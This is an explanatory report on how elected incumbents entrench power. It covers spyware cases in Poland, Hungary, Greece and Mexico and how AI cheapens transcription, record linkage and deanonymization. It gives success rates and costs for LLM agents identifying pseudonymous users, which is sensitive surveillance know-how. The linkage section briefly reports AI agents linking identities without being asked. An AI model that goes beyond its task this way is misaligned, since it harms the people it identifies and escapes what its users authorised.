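# How frontier AI could help incumbents entrench power within elected democracies

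## How elected leaders weaken competition without ending elections

Elected governments sometimes use the powers of office to make their defeat less likely while still holding elections. Some have spied on opponents. Others have arranged for allies to take over newspapers and broadcasters, or paid for large numbers of fake supporters online. These methods predate current AI, but they all take labour, much of it reading, writing and sorting, and AI systems can now do a large part of that labour cheaply. How much this helps an incumbent government stay in power depends on what else the methods require.

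An incumbent is the leader or party that holds government office and faces the next election. Entrenchment means using the powers of that office to make losing a future election less likely, by means other than openly persuading voters. A single act, such as tapping a rival's phone, can count as entrenchment. When such acts add up, political scientists use the term executive aggrandizement, which means that an elected leader weakens the checks imposed by voters, courts, parliament and others without suspending democratic institutions.

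The political scientist Nancy Bermeo coined the term "executive aggrandizement" in 2016 to describe how elected leaders "weaken checks on executive power one by one". Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, narrowed the definition so that researchers could count cases. Under this definition, a leader must attack both horizontal and vertical accountability at roughly the same time. Horizontal accountability is to other parts of the state, chiefly courts, parliament and auditors, and vertical accountability is to voters and the opposition. Laebens argues that a government that changes only one of them may be experimenting within democratic bounds, but a government that attacks both probably wants to undermine democracy itself.

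To find such leaders, Laebens used data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks several thousand country experts to rate political institutions for each year. Five ratings measured horizontal accountability, including whether the government obeys the high court and whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice. Seven measured vertical accountability, including harassment of journalists, media censorship and the independence of the election authority. A country became a candidate if at least one rating of each kind fell significantly within five years, by a fairly lenient statistical standard. Laebens then read country reports and press accounts, and excluded episodes with another cause, such as an economic crisis. This left 23 cases, and three more from earlier scholarship brought the total to 26 in democracies between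 1989 and 2019. The leaders range from Hugo Chávez and Evo Morales on the left to Viktor Orbán and Jair Bolsonaro on the right.

Most of these attempts failed. Of the 22 that had run their course when Laebens wrote, six ended in a takeover, meaning that voters and institutions could no longer realistically remove the incumbent. In eleven, the leader left by ordinary means, six after losing an election and five at the end of a term limit. The other five leaders left in less regular ways, from forced resignation to overthrow. The true failure rate may be higher, because expert ratings tend to register an attempt only once it has partly worked, and so probably miss attempts that courts or parliaments blocked early. These outcomes are not final. Hungary, one of the six takeovers, voted its government out in 2026. Laebens left Mexico's case open, but V-Dem's annual *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord,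 Altman and colleagues, 2026) now classes the country as an electoral autocracy, a state that holds multiparty elections on terms too unfair to count as democratic.

The risk of prosecution also gives leaders who have begun to weaken competition a strong reason not to lose office. At least ten of the sixteen who had left office later faced legal charges.

### Telling entrenchment from a coup and from ordinary politics

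A coup suspends democratic institutions suddenly and by force. Laebens therefore excludes Alberto Fujimori of Peru, who shut down congress and the courts with the army's help. President Yoon Suk Yeol's failed attempt to impose martial law in South Korea in 2024 is the same kind of case. The success of such attempts depends on whether soldiers obey over a few hours or days. Entrenchment is slower, often legal in form, and keeps elections in place. It has also become the more common way for democracies to break down. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng cite a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik in which executive takeovers, as opposed to military coups, rose from about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s to about 90% more recently.

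Abuse is harder to distinguish from ordinary politics. Every incumbent gets more airtime than their rivals, chooses when to announce good news and takes credit for new roads. The legal form of a change is a poor guide to whether it is an abuse. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues point out in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that Rafael Correa abolished term limits in Ecuador to seek a third term, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as part of centralizing authority. Fernando Henrique Cardoso extended the presidential term limit in Brazil but is not on Laebens's list, because he did not otherwise try to expand the powers of the office.

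A workable test is to judge each step an incumbent takes separately and count it as entrenchment if it meets three conditions: it uses state power, meaning money, data, staff or legal authority that the incumbent has only by virtue of office; it serves one side; and it either depends on concealment or resists reversal. An advertising campaign that the governing party pays for from its own funds does not meet the first condition. A pension increase a month before polling day uses public money and helps the government, but it is ordinary politics, even if it is cynical, because voters can see it and the next parliament can undo it. A security service secretly reading the messages of the opposition's campaign manager meets all three conditions. So does a law that gives loyalists long, protected terms on the board that awards broadcasting licences, because a new government would inherit the board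 even though the law is public.

The condition about serving one side is the hardest to judge in practice. Governments can nearly always offer a neutral reason, such as terrorism, tax evasion or foreign interference, and sometimes the reason is true. Laebens concedes that two reasonable observers can disagree about whether the same reform corrects democratic institutions or subverts them. Evidence about targets helps, such as whether tax inspectors visited only critical newspapers or whether the people under surveillance had anything in common besides their politics. A court with access to the files can often settle the question, but a journalist working from a leaked list often cannot.

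### What a step needs

Any step of this kind needs money, skilled labour, people willing to act, a low risk of exposure, and access to data, to channels that reach the public, or to legal powers.

Spying on an opposition leader requires five things. The government has to pay for the software. It needs technicians to install it and analysts to make sense of thousands of messages. It needs a warrant, or a technical way into the phone without one. An officer has to sign the order and others have to carry it out. Everyone involved has to expect that the target, the courts and the press will not find out. Other methods need a different mix. Creating fake supporters online takes a lot of writing but almost no privileged access, since anyone can open an account. Pressuring a newspaper owner takes little labour but a lot of access, through a licence up for renewal, a tax file or a state advertising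 budget.

One of these requirements cannot always make up for another. Money buys labour, but it does not give a ministry a legal power it lacks. Each additional participant is another person who must be willing to help and who might expose the plan. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an essay from a careers-advice nonprofit, argues that large undertakings have always needed large workforces (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak), and that leaders have had to persuade those workforces that the project was at least acceptable. If AI systems did the work, a small group would not need to persuade them. The essay's scenarios are speculative and concern the seizure of whole governments, including coups by automated armies. The mechanism would also matter at a smaller scale, wherever software replaces an official who could have refused.

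The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, which learn from text and can read, write and reason in ordinary language. An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as browsers and databases. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers usually run these models on servers they control, so they can cut off a customer. An open-weight model's files are public, so anyone can run and alter it without the developer's consent. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. Agents built on the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and an operator can run many agents at once.

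AI agents are useful to a security service because they can search through personal data. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists personal communications, social media posts, bank records and location data among the material they can search, and notes that falling running costs are bringing such tools within reach of poorer states. The ability to do harm does not show that harm has occurred. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) reports that some observers call the effect of generative AI on elections so far "overblown", because its effect in 2024 fell well short of what people had feared.

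### Measuring the decline

Researchers disagree about whether entrenchment is becoming more common, largely because they disagree about how to measure it. A guide from the academic network Democratic Erosion (2025) sets out the trade-offs. Expert ratings can cover things that can't be counted, such as the independence of judges, but may be biased. Objective indicators, such as whether the ruling party lost, depend less on judgement but can miss important parts of the process. Event data record particular acts in particular places, so they show how erosion happens in practice but are hard to add up across countries.

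Using V-Dem's expert ratings, Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and only 13 of those still are. Media censorship is the most common tactic, found in 32 of the 44. Elections have held up better than freedom of expression. Worldwide, the quality of elections is falling in 22 countries, while freedom of expression is falling in 44. The average country's democracy score has dropped 10% from its 2012 peak. When countries are weighted by population, which makes India and the United States count for far more, the average has dropped 30% from its 2003 peak.

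Little and Meng looked for the same decline using facts that take little judgement to record, and mostly did not find it. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, 234 leaders reached the end of a term and could not legally run again. Of these, 60 made a serious attempt to get round the term limit and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over time. The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, but murders of journalists have fallen since about 2008.

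These findings could be reconciled with the expert ratings if experts have become gloomier, perhaps because the press now writes so much about democratic decline, or if leaders have moved to subtler methods that simple counts do not capture. Little and Meng reasonably doubt that the second explanation is enough, because if subtle methods worked, incumbents should be winning more often and by wider margins, and they are not. But they acknowledge that incumbents might have governed worse in recent years and used unfair means to make up for it, in which case incumbents could lose as often as before even though elections had become less fair. Little and Meng knew of no evidence either way.

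Knutsen and colleagues, who include several of V-Dem's leading researchers, answered that the objective indicators are too easily satisfied to detect modern backsliding. One indicator grades legislative elections on a seven-point scale, but five of the seven points describe legislatures in which the opposition holds no seats, so a leader can do a lot of damage before the score changes. They also checked their own data for signs that experts had become more pessimistic. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed earlier scores, and those who had did not lean towards pessimism. Between 2012 and 2022, scores fell clearly in 32 countries, rose in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100, which is hard to reconcile with a general rise in pessimism. They admit, though, that their statistical model could not correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at once.

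*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether experts' pessimism about democracy worldwide biases their ratings of their own countries. The researchers surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide. A random half answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means a steeper decline, this group's average rating was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The same question did make experts significantly gloomier about their country's restaurants. Marquardt and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that experts keep their mood out of their professional judgements. However, the plausible range for the effect on democracy ratings, from a drop of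 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, leaves room for a modest bias, and V-Dem's own researchers ran the test. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Helmke and Rau used 19 waves of surveys about American democracy from a separate project and also found no sign of the bias, though they could not test for it directly.

A modest bias in experts' ratings would matter for the global average but hardly at all for the worst cases. The average country's score has fallen by about 0.04 since 2012, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 2009 and 2025, Hungary's score fell by 0.45 and Serbia's and India's by 0.31 each, and no one has proposed that experts' mood changed enough to explain drops that large. Little and Meng name Hungary and Venezuela as real cases of backsliding. *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their reply to critics, adds that they do not claim experts have miscoded any individual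 country. The dispute is about how widespread backsliding is, and the evidence on that question supports less alarm than the headline figures suggest.

Scores for digital repression carry the same uncertainty. *Measuring Digital Repression* (Feldstein, 2023) defines the term as the use of digital technology to surveil, coerce or manipulate people in order to deter activities or beliefs that challenge the state. The definition covers dictatorships as well as democracies, and North Korea and Turkmenistan ranked highest for 2022. Feldstein and Joshi report that the mean score across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and that the number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. They include the United States, Argentina and Italy among the countries with historically low scores that have seen increases.

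The figures very probably come from the Digital Repression Index that Feldstein maintains. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)* (Feldstein, 2022) draws on five ratings from the Digital Society Project, which uses V-Dem's infrastructure. They cover government monitoring of social media, false information spread domestically by the government and by parties, social media shutdowns, and social media censorship. A statistical model is used to estimate one underlying quantity from such ratings, so a score of 0.16 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. The 2021 edition also adjusted the ratings for how many people use social media. If the newer scores keep that adjustment, part of the rise could reflect a growing online population rather than harsher governments. The number of countries above the mean adds little information, because the mean itself changed.

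Feldstein and Joshi write that AI is "undoubtedly" a big factor in the increase. They may be right, but this is their judgement, because none of the five ratings measures whether a government used AI.

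## Spying on opponents: what elected governments have done

Political spying by a government has four steps. Someone chooses a target, and technicians or a phone company provide access to the target's phone or records. Analysts then sift the material. Finally, someone with a political interest leaks it, builds a smear from it, or uses it to learn a rival's plans in advance. The sifting is mostly reading, which language models can now largely do.

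The oldest method is the wiretap, in which a phone company copies calls and texts on the state's orders. It is cheap, but it misses calls and messages on encrypted apps. Spyware avoids this problem by secretly taking over the phone itself and copying its messages, calls and location. Two products recur in the European cases: Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, and Predator, from Intellexa, a group of companies that had an office in Athens. Predator typically needed the target to tap a link, while later versions of Pegasus could infect a phone without any action by the target. Experts from Poland's Internal Security Agency concluded that Pegasus could take a wide range of data without the user's knowledge or consent, according to *Opinie biegłych ABW dotyczące bezpieczeństwa i funkcjonowania systemu Pegasus*, a notice from the national prosecutor's office (Prokuratura Krajowa).

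Forensic examination can often show that spyware reached a phone, but it rarely shows who gave the order, which is what most of the disputes in these cases are about.

### Poland

In 2019 Krzysztof Brejza was running the parliamentary election campaign of Poland's largest opposition party. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that examines hacked phones, later found that someone had broken into his phone with Pegasus spyware during the campaign, according to TVN24's *Senator Brejza*, which draws on Associated Press reporting. Citizen Lab counted 33 intrusions between April and October. State television, then under the influence of the governing Law and Justice party (PiS), broadcast doctored versions of messages from the phone. The intruders could also have read the opposition's plans as its staff made them. PiS won the October election, keeping its majority in the lower house but losing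 the Senate.

The findings became public in December 2021. Nordot reported that Jarosław Kaczyński, the PiS leader, denied the spying allegations. Former officials have said that courts approved the surveillance of Brejza as part of an investigation into invoices at a town hall his father ran. Prosecutors never charged Brejza in that investigation.

After PiS lost power in 2023, the new justice minister, Adam Bodnar, told parliament in April 2024 that state agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. This total includes ordinary criminal suspects, so it is not a count of political targets. TVP Info's *Jaka była skala Pegasusa w Polsce* reports that prosecutors wrote to 31 of the people affected, including public figures and people the press had not already named. Nordot cites Polish media reports that the PiS government had also watched its own prominent politicians. If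 those reports are correct, the government used Pegasus to control allies as well as to weaken rivals.

A parliamentary inquiry presented its report on 12 October 2026 after hearing 77 witnesses. According to Trela's *Komisja śledcza ds. Pegasusa przedstawiła raport. Są zawiadomienia do prokuratury* (2026), it put the purchase price at 33.4 million złoty and found that more than 8 million went to the firm that brokered the deal. The inquiry referred eleven people to prosecutors, including the former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro and Mariusz Kamiński, who had coordinated the secret services. It mainly alleges that they exceeded their powers and neglected their duties. It also holds both men politically responsible for illegal use of the system, according to Wirtualna Polska's *Przedstawili raport komisji ds. Pegasusa* (2026).

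These are the conclusions of politicians, most of them from parties that opposed PiS when it governed. The Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges PiS had chosen, ruled in September 2024 that the inquiry's mandate was unconstitutional, and PiS politicians cited the ruling when they refused to cooperate. Kaczyński announced that most of the party's MPs would stay away from the closed session on the report, according to Wirtualna Polska's *Raport komisji ws. Pegasusa w Sejmie. Zapowiedź Kaczyńskiego* (2026). A day after the debate, Prime Minister Donald Tusk, who leads the government that succeeded PiS, alleged that the services had wiretapped him too, according to Euronews' *Tusk o systemie Pegasus* (2026).

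The criminal cases have moved slowly:

| When | Whom prosecutors charged | Accusation | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Michał Woś, former deputy justice minister | Giving 25 million złoty from the Justice Fund to buy Pegasus | In effect denied guilt |
| February 2026 | Two former heads of security agencies | Approving Pegasus despite knowing of legal shortcomings | Both deny wrongdoing |
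| June 2026 | Three officers of the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA) | Watching a lawyer without a court's consent and falsifying documents | All deny guilt |
| November 2026 | A former national police chief | Neglecting duties in connection with Pegasus | Denies guilt |

The Justice Fund is public money intended mainly for crime victims. Radio Lublin's *Prokuratura Krajowa przedstawiła zarzuty byłemu wiceministrowi sprawiedliwości* (2024) reported the charge against Woś. The sources for the later charges are Notes from Poland's *Poland charges former security chiefs over use of Pegasus spyware* (2026), Zielińska's *Szpiegowali adwokata Pegasusem bez zgody sądu i ukrywali to w dokumentach* (2026), and Gazeta.pl's *Afera Pegasusa. Były komendant główny z zarzutami*.

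The most important Polish ruling on this kind of spyware came from an ordinary criminal trial unrelated to Brejza. The Court of Appeal in Wrocław acquitted one defendant and reduced another's sentence after rejecting evidence that the CBA had gathered, most probably with Pegasus. It excluded this evidence because, in its view, Polish law does not allow a tool that intrudes so deeply into a device, and because the head of the CBA had twice refused to show the court the full grounds for the surveillance. Prosecutors appealed to the Supreme Court, which sat only once in nearly three years. The case must now start again because the judge in charge retired in October 2026, as Rzeczpospolita's *Czy Pegasus jest legalny?* (2026) explains.

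### Hungary

In July 2021 an international group of journalists published the Pegasus Project, based on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients had apparently selected, though NSO disputed this. About 300 of the numbers were Hungarian. A number's presence on the list does not prove that the phone was infected, so the number of targets is unknown. Amnesty International technicians confirmed infections on several Hungarian phones, including that of the investigative journalist Szabolcs Panyi. That November a senior politician from the governing party, Fidesz, acknowledged that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus, but the government did not publish the price.

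In Hungary a minister could approve surveillance for national security without asking a judge. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016, in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*, that this system violated the right to private life, but the government kept it. In January 2022 Hungary's data protection authority concluded that the Pegasus spyware cases it had examined were lawful. Fidesz, the governing party, won the April election with a two-thirds majority, and prosecutors closed their Pegasus investigation in June.

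The people affected have learned very little since. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ) has given legal help to Panyi, three other journalists, a lawyer, a Belgian student activist and a person who wishes to remain anonymous. None of its clients received a meaningful explanation, according to Magyar Hírlap's *A TASZ szerint az érintetteknek is tudniuk kell* (2026). Since the change of government in 2026, Panyi has again asked two intelligence agencies who ordered the surveillance and why, but they have not replied.

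Viktor Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. On 4 December 2026 Magyar, by then prime minister, presented the results of an internal review of the secret services. According to the review, the Constitution Protection Office, Hungary's main domestic intelligence agency, watched government critics and the opposition without justification. It also illegally collected information on businesspeople, public figures and influencers, as Veridica's *Viktor Orban ar fi folosit serviciile secrete maghiare în scopuri politice* reported. Magyar said the targets included himself, his relatives, and the people who registered and organised Tisza's rallies, according to RTL's *Magyar Péter* (2026). ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026) reported that the review identified forty cases that may have legal consequences.

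Two of the episodes went beyond listening in. In July 2025 the authorities questioned two IT specialists linked to Tisza over an accusation involving child abuse material. According to Veridica, the police found no such material on the seized devices but did find signs of an operation to break into Tisza's computer system. Investigative journalists had already revealed this case in March 2026, so Magyar is not the only source for it. In the other episode, according to ta3, Orbán's government tried and failed to link Tisza to Ukrainian intelligence on the basis of invented testimony from a young IT specialist.

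Most of these claims are still allegations by the government that succeeded Orbán's. The review is classified, and Magyar, who presented it, is both one of the alleged victims of the surveillance and the politician who gains most from the findings. He had also dismissed four intelligence chiefs at once earlier in the year. Fidesz denies any breach of the law, and Orbán's spokesman says the government obeyed every statute. That could be true without refuting the main charge, because the law let ministers approve surveillance that the European Court of Human Rights considered inadequately controlled.

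András Telkes, a former deputy head of Hungary's foreign intelligence agency, said that operations against journalists and opposition politicians would have needed a political decision, according to RTL's *Magyar Péter szerint újságírókat is titkosszolgálati eszközökkel próbáltak lejáratni* (2026). His statement is an informed opinion about how the services work and does not identify who gave any particular order. Better evidence may come from the criminal complaints that Gazda (2026) reported in *Telex* two days before Magyar's press conference, or from the parts of the review that a parliamentary committee may declassify. Gábor Vona, a former opposition leader, has asked for the review to go back further than the last two years (Karóczkai, *Vona Gábor Magyar Péternek*, 2026). A two-year review would miss the Pegasus cases from before 2021.

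### Greece

In September 2021, Nikos Androulakis, a member of the European Parliament, was running for the leadership of PASOK, a Greek opposition party. That month, the national intelligence service, EYP, began an official wiretap on his phone, and someone texted him a link that would have installed Predator spyware. He did not click the link. The wiretap ended soon after he won the leadership in December.

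Both operations came to light in the summer of 2022, when the European Parliament's technicians checked the phone and found the message. Androulakis filed a complaint in July. Within two weeks the head of EYP and the prime minister's closest aide had resigned, and Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis had admitted the wiretap. He called it legal but politically unacceptable and said he had not known about it, although he had placed EYP under his own office in 2019. The government has never publicly explained why the service considered Androulakis a matter of national security. It denies having bought or used Predator.

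The Greek data protection authority traced Predator spyware messages to 87 people, including ministers, journalists and military officers. EYP, the Greek intelligence service, had also wiretapped 27 of them. An overlap that large suggests, but does not prove, that the same people chose targets for both. A Supreme Court prosecutor concluded in July 2024 that nothing tied EYP or any other state agency to Predator. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people connected with the companies behind Predator, including Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian. They remained free pending appeal. The verdict establishes that illegal surveillance took place and that these four took part, but not who in Greece wanted the targets watched. The price of the Greek operation is therefore also unknown.

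Androulakis had more success in challenging the secrecy around state wiretaps. In 2024 Greece's highest administrative court struck down a 2021 ban on telling people that the state had wiretapped them for national security. By then Mitsotakis's party had won the 2023 election with about 41% of the vote. Androulakis's party, PASOK, rose from 8% to 12%.

### Mexico

Mexico bought Pegasus years before Poland or Hungary, and Mexican governments from different parties have faced accusations of abusing it. In 2017 Citizen Lab and Mexican rights groups published text messages with Pegasus links sent to journalists, lawyers, anti-corruption campaigners and the teenage son of the journalist Carmen Aristegui. Ricardo Anaya, the leader of the opposition party PAN, and two other senior PAN politicians had received such messages in 2016. The messages show attempts to infect the phones, but not whether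 the attempts succeeded. President Enrique Peña Nieto acknowledged that the government owned surveillance technology but denied using it against critics.

The 2021 leak contained about 15,000 Mexican numbers, including those of at least 50 people close to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who was then the main opposition figure on the left but had become president by the time of the leak. His government said previous governments had spent about $61 million on Pegasus. The attorney general's office alone had signed a $32 million contract in 2014. Peña Nieto's party still lost the 2018 election, in which its candidate finished third with about 16% of the vote.

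Only one person, an employee of a private company linked to the sale of the spyware, has stood trial for the surveillance of Aristegui. In January 2024 a judge acquitted the defendant for lack of proof but accepted that someone had spied on Aristegui. No court has established who ordered the targeting of PAN's leaders.

López Obrador promised that the spying would stop. In 2022 Citizen Lab confirmed Pegasus infections, dating from 2019 to 2021, on the phones of two journalists and a human rights defender. Leaked army documents suggested that the military was a customer. López Obrador denied that the government spied on anyone, and his party won the 2024 election by a wide margin. The change of government had replaced the officials in charge, but the agencies and the demand for Pegasus remained.

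### Effects on votes and on speech

Nobody has shown how many votes any of these operations moved. Incumbents won the next election in Poland, Hungary and Greece and lost it in Mexico, but the results had many other causes. In 2019 PiS finished about 16 points ahead of Brejza's coalition, a gap that access to one campaign chief's phone is unlikely to explain. An effect of one or two points is possible and could decide a close race. To detect it, researchers would need to know what the government learned and what it did differently as a result, and any records of that are secret.

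Hungarian voters in 2022 and Greek voters in 2023 re-elected their governments despite knowing about the surveillance, while Polish voters removed theirs in 2023. Exposure did not reliably lead to an incumbent's defeat, which weakens the deterrent for future incumbents.

There is better evidence, from a different setting, that surveillance makes people more cautious. *Chilling Effects* (Jonathon Penney, 2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped significantly after the 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the United States. In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance* (Elizabeth Stoycheff, 2016), participants who were reminded that the government monitors online activity became less willing to give their opinion if they thought most people disagreed with them. Both studies concern mass surveillance by an agency that was not working for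 a political party. Spyware reaches far fewer people, but they include journalists' sources and campaign staff, whose silence matters more. It also frightens only people who know or suspect they are being watched, and TASZ points out that many Hungarian targets still do not know.

### What the operations cost, and what held them back

Spyware companies sell access by the number of phones. According to a price list that *The New York Times* published in 2016, NSO charged $500,000 for installation and another $650,000 to break into ten phones. In a leaked 2022 offer, Intellexa asked €8 million for a package that could infect ten phones at once and a hundred in total. Poland's 33.4 million złoty, divided among 578 people, comes to about 58,000 złoty (roughly €13,000) each, before wages and any later fees. A government can easily afford that for a rival's campaign chief but not for every local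 activist, so officials with these licences had to choose whom to target.

Dependence on the seller also constrained the CBA. Trela quotes the Polish inquiry's chair as saying that the CBA lacked the passwords to some administrator accounts on its own system and that the manufacturer held control. Data from the phones also left the country. According to Prokuratura Krajowa's *Aktualności Prokuratury Krajowej*, an inspection found that the system needed a security accreditation it never received. The agencies used it anyway because no independent inspector stopped them at the time.

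Legal approval for surveillance was easy to get. Polish judges approved it without learning which tool the agencies would use, and one of them, Igor Tuleya, has said that he very probably approved the use of Pegasus without knowing it. TVP Info's *Bodnar o Pegasusie* reports that Bodnar, citing the state auditor, argued that courts should receive all the available material before they decide. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in May 2024 that Poland's surveillance law gave people too little protection. In Greece, a single prosecutor attached to EYP could approve a wiretap, and the country's privacy regulator counted more than 15,000 national-security orders in 2021. The need for court approval in Poland still had some value. If the charges against the three CBA officers are true, they had to falsify documents to get round it, and those documents are now evidence against them.

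Of the resources this spying required, analysts' time is the hardest to measure, because none of the four governments has published figures for it. A hacked phone can yield years of messages, most of them irrelevant, and somebody has to find the few that are politically useful. Polish prosecutors were willing to pay for help with analysis. In 2021 the national prosecutor's office bought a system called Hermes for 15 million złoty, nearly half the price of Pegasus, according to TVP Info's *Hermes nowy system szpiegowski kupiono w 2021 roku*. The newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* described Hermes as spyware more advanced than Pegasus, intended for illegal surveillance of politicians, judges and prosecutors. Bogdan Święczkowski, the office's head at the time, denied that it had bought any spyware. The state auditor, NIK, largely supports his denial. It classed Hermes as essentially a tool for analysing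 open sources, though it criticised the office for failing to justify buying it without competitive bidding.

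## What AI makes cheaper in political surveillance, and where it errs

Governments have often collected more data than they could read. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), Ball recalls that when Edward Snowden exposed the mass data collection of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, the agency had spent billions of dollars on it. The only success it could show Congress was the discovery of an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents at the time, argues that the NSA was collecting more than it could analyse. Language models remove much of that limit, though they help more with some tasks than others.

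### Transcribing and summarising intercepted material

AI can process recorded calls, voice messages and the contents of hacked phones. A speech-recognition model turns the audio into text. A language model then summarises each conversation and lists names and dates, and an analyst can query it about, for example, which donors a candidate met last month. If a security service monitors thirty people who each spend two hours a day on the phone, it collects 60 hours of audio a day, enough to occupy seven or eight full-time listeners. Software can transcribe and summarise that audio the same day, leaving one analyst to check the interesting parts.

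In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said their agencies used AI for work ranging "from summarisation to ideation" and to find key information in large amounts of data, according to *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study by the British campaign group Privacy International. The group also concludes that agencies "likely" use AI to map relationships and pick targets, but it infers this from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. None of that evidence shows either agency using AI against domestic opponents.

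Neither agency has published how often its summaries are wrong. Transcription errors are easier to measure. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that about 1% of the transcripts they made with OpenAI's Whisper model contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. Newer models probably invent less. An invented sentence matters little if an officer replays the recording before anyone acts on the transcript. Omissions are harder to catch, because nobody is likely to replay a conversation that the summary left out.

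### Linking separate databases

Linking means joining records that different bodies hold about the same person, such as tax files, vehicle registrations, visa applications and location data bought from commercial brokers. If two files share an identity number, ordinary software can join them. If they do not, AI helps by estimating whether two differently spelled names with similar addresses belong to one person.

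*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which one file has no names. It used film ratings that Netflix had released without its customers' names and that earlier researchers had matched to public profiles on the film site IMDb. When there was least information about each person, AI agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for the older statistical method. The agents also sometimes linked people without being asked to. The gain in accuracy is moderate, and the bigger change for a government may be that it no longer needs a specialist to write a matching program for each new pair of files.

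In the United States, agencies have also gained access to more files. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified records more freely. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, also buys data. In September 2025 it paid the company Penlink $2 million for two tools, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools*. One of them, Webloc, shows which phones were in a given place at a given time and where else they have been. The other, Tangles, tries to identify faces in pictures and keeps watch lists of social media accounts. ICE can search both without a warrant. The project also lists a $30 million contract for the data-analysis company Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, a platform meant to give ICE "near real-time visibility" of people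 who leave the country on their own. Mass surveillance of Americans was one issue in Anthropic's 2026 contract dispute with the Pentagon.

These tools serve immigration enforcement, and their existence does not show that anyone has used them against a political party. But merged records are easy to use for other purposes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. Two of the features that made abuse easier, in democracies and autocracies alike, were that police and security bodies could draw on administrative data gathered for something else, and that the staff who were supposed to check a system's output often did not. The paper covers only systems with enough public documentation to study, so it cannot show how common either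 problem is.

A check of voter rolls in Texas shows how linking records can produce errors. In October 2025 the state announced that it had compared more than 18 million registered voters with federal citizenship data and found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". Officials in Travis County then found that about a quarter of the 97 people flagged there had already shown the state proof of citizenship. The check used ordinary database matching, with no language model. If the federal records were out of date, using a model would have sped up the matching without correcting the errors.

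### Identifying the people behind anonymous accounts

People who write under a pseudonym still mention their jobs, cities, former employers and hobbies. A patient investigator can combine these details from everything an account has posted until only one person fits, and a language model can do the same in minutes.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could identify people from their online posts. The test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person, and could decline to answer. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so about 90% of its answers were right. Each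 attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The 67% is too high for the general public, because people who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25% and 52%. People who have written more are also easier to identify. In a separate test, the researchers tried to match users across Reddit's film forums using only their opinions of films. When the method was set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

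Identifying anonymous people with newer models does not require a frontier developer's cooperation. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit, and asked agents to name the person behind each one. The five best configurations succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases, taking between 41 and 258 seconds on average, and two of them used open-weight models. The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. Among the six strongest configurations with web search, fewer than half of all proposed names were correct, but 89% to 97% of those marked high-confidence were.

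The failures could hurt bystanders. When the right person appeared in an agent's search results but the agent did not choose them, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. They found verifiable matches for only 43 (3.4%), though they used a smaller model for part of this work and had no list of correct answers. The rate for careful people with little online presence is probably much closer to 3.4% than to 48%.

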